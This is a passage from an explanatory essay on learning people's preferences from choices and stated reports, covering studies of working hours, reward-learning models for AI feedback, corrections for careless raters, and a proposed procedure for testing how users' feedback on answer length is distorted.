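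The method also estimates what people would do, which may differ from what they want. Someone who is ill may want a job but be out of work because no employer will hire her. In terms of the earlier model, the estimate still includes g.

### Choices between hypothetical jobs

Researchers can remove g by describing two jobs and asking which one a person would take, because the description fixes the options. They can also vary hours and pay independently, which few employers do. This still leaves the distortion r, so they need some real choices to check the answers against.

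Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais did this in 2017 with people applying for real call-centre jobs. In a 2018 study, Matthew Wiswall and Basit Zafar presented New York students with hypothetical jobs. Méango and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that carefully designed hypothetical choices give estimates of preferences similar to those from actual choices, but warn that concerns about systematic bias remain.

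The studies have different strengths. Applicants choosing between real vacancies have a reason to answer truthfully. Students haven't yet settled into a career, so a pull towards current hours should affect them less than it affected the Dutch women. The agreement between hypothetical and real choices is also more informative than the agreement in the three-job example, at least where researchers controlled the real options too, because a shortage of certain jobs can't then explain the match. But the averages can agree even if many individuals would choose differently in real life.

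### Learning from several kinds of feedback

In 2020, Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proposed treating every kind of feedback as a choice, which also gives AI researchers a way to combine evidence. In their model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its reward), where β measures how reliably people pick the better option. An algorithm can multiply the probabilities of a comparison, a demonstration and a correction to find the reward that best explains all three.

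If each kind of feedback has its own β, the algorithm can give more weight to careful judgments. When one option is better by 1, people with a β of 1 pick it 73 per cent of the time, and people with a β of 0.5 pick it 62 per cent. But β can describe only noise. With any positive β, the better option is still the more likely choice, so β can't explain why workers who prefer 30 hours mostly answer "40". The algorithm would conclude that they prefer 40.

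*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the recipe to six kinds of feedback, including comparisons and demonstrations. In a rating, the behaviour is fixed and a person chooses a number on a scale. In descriptive feedback, she gives a value to an action in a certain situation, such as braking late at a crossing. The experiments showed that varied types of feedback can produce good reward models. But the feedback was simulated, so they couldn't show whether a real person's ratings and demonstrations share a bias.

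A developer could instead give a language model both kinds of evidence and let it weigh them. Ellis and Huang found that the weighting depends on the model. When someone's past choices and written prompt led to different predictions, Claude was more likely than GPT-5.4 to follow the prompt. Ellis and Huang think this is consistent with how the two models are trained. With this approach, nobody chooses the weighting for the task, and it may change with the next model.

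An AI can also ask the user before acting. Ellis and Huang imagine a traveller who tells an AI to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cheapest ticket costs $1,100, a ticket with a short layover costs $1,300, and she would pay $400 to avoid the wait. Buying the cheapest ticket then leaves her $200 worse off. If the AI estimates an even chance that she minds waiting, asking her first is worth $100 on average. If the chance is only 5 per cent, asking is worth $10 and may not justify the interruption. The wording of the question can also distort her answer. "Do you mind a long wait?" encourages her to say yes, so it would be better to show her both tickets.

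Another approach is to model raters' mistakes. Suppose raters judge carefully 80 per cent of the time and otherwise click at random. If one response is better by 1, the share who choose it is

0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.68,

from which the Bradley-Terry formula would infer a difference of only 0.78. Developers can estimate the share of random clicks by including some pairs in which one answer is obviously bad. If raters get 10 per cent of these wrong, they are guessing about 20 per cent of the time. This costs some extra judgments, and the correction will be too small if people guess more often on difficult pairs. It also does nothing about a liking for long answers, because careful raters may share it.

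### A procedure for designing feedback

Suppose an assistant's users value short answers at 0, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0.5, and the assistant writes long answers 80 per cent of the time. A designer who counts which answers users copy could wrongly conclude that they prefer long ones, as happened with 40-hour jobs. A survey that asks whether users are happy with the present length could lead to the same mistake. The following steps would help the designer find it. They are inferred from the research on hours and AI feedback, and nobody has tested them together.

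1. Record every option the assistant showed, including those that users ignored. This detects cases where an answer is popular only because it is common. A designer who forgets some options may also become too sure of the result. In the experiments of Freedman and colleagues, a robot that knew only some of the person's options tended towards overconfidence, while one that credited her with extra options tended towards underconfidence. The record can't reveal what users might have preferred outside the product, or answers the assistant never wrote.

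2. Vary the options at random, for example by giving each length to a third of requests. This detects the influence of circumstances, such as short answers going mainly to people in a hurry. It can't show whether users copied an answer on impulse, or what they would want if everyone else's assistant changed as well.

3. Vary the wording at random. One group could first say whether they are satisfied or want a change, as the Dutch women did, another could name their preferred length straight away, and a third could choose between two samples. Large differences would show that the answers depend on the question. A bias that all three versions share would go unnoticed.

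4. Ask about reasons and obstacles. "What stopped you from asking for a shorter answer?" may uncover users who assumed the assistant couldn't write one, which is a form of resignation. Asking whether they would want the same behaviour in everyone's assistant can reveal rivalry between users. Neither question will detect influences that people don't notice in themselves, and a liking for length may be one of these.

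5. Follow up with the same users once they know how things turned out, and include a random group that had a different version of the assistant. This detects answers that seemed good only at first, and the second group helps to show whether the assistant changed what people want. It can't show whether such a change was for the better, and it misses people who have stopped using the assistant and don't reply.

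With each user's consent, the designer should also keep that user's answers together with the record of what they did. Otherwise the designer is like a researcher who has people's answers from one survey and their behaviour from another. Keeping the two together reduces privacy, and users who refuse may differ from those who agree.

Small samples can reveal large distortions. If a change of wording moved the share who prefer long answers from 66.5 to 30.7 per cent, about 30 people in each group would normally be enough to detect it. Detecting a shift from 50 to 55 per cent would take nearly 1,600 in each group. A small team could start with a rough test of several wordings and reserve the expensive follow-up for questions where different wordings produce different answers.

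Choices and reports may still conflict after all this. If they do, the designer shouldn't average them, because an average of two distorted signals can be further from the truth than the better one. For the length of answers, an easier solution is to let users set it and change it at any time. A similar setting would help less with flattery, since a user who enjoys it may never switch it off. It would also help less with embellished job applications, since each applicant has a reason to leave it on.
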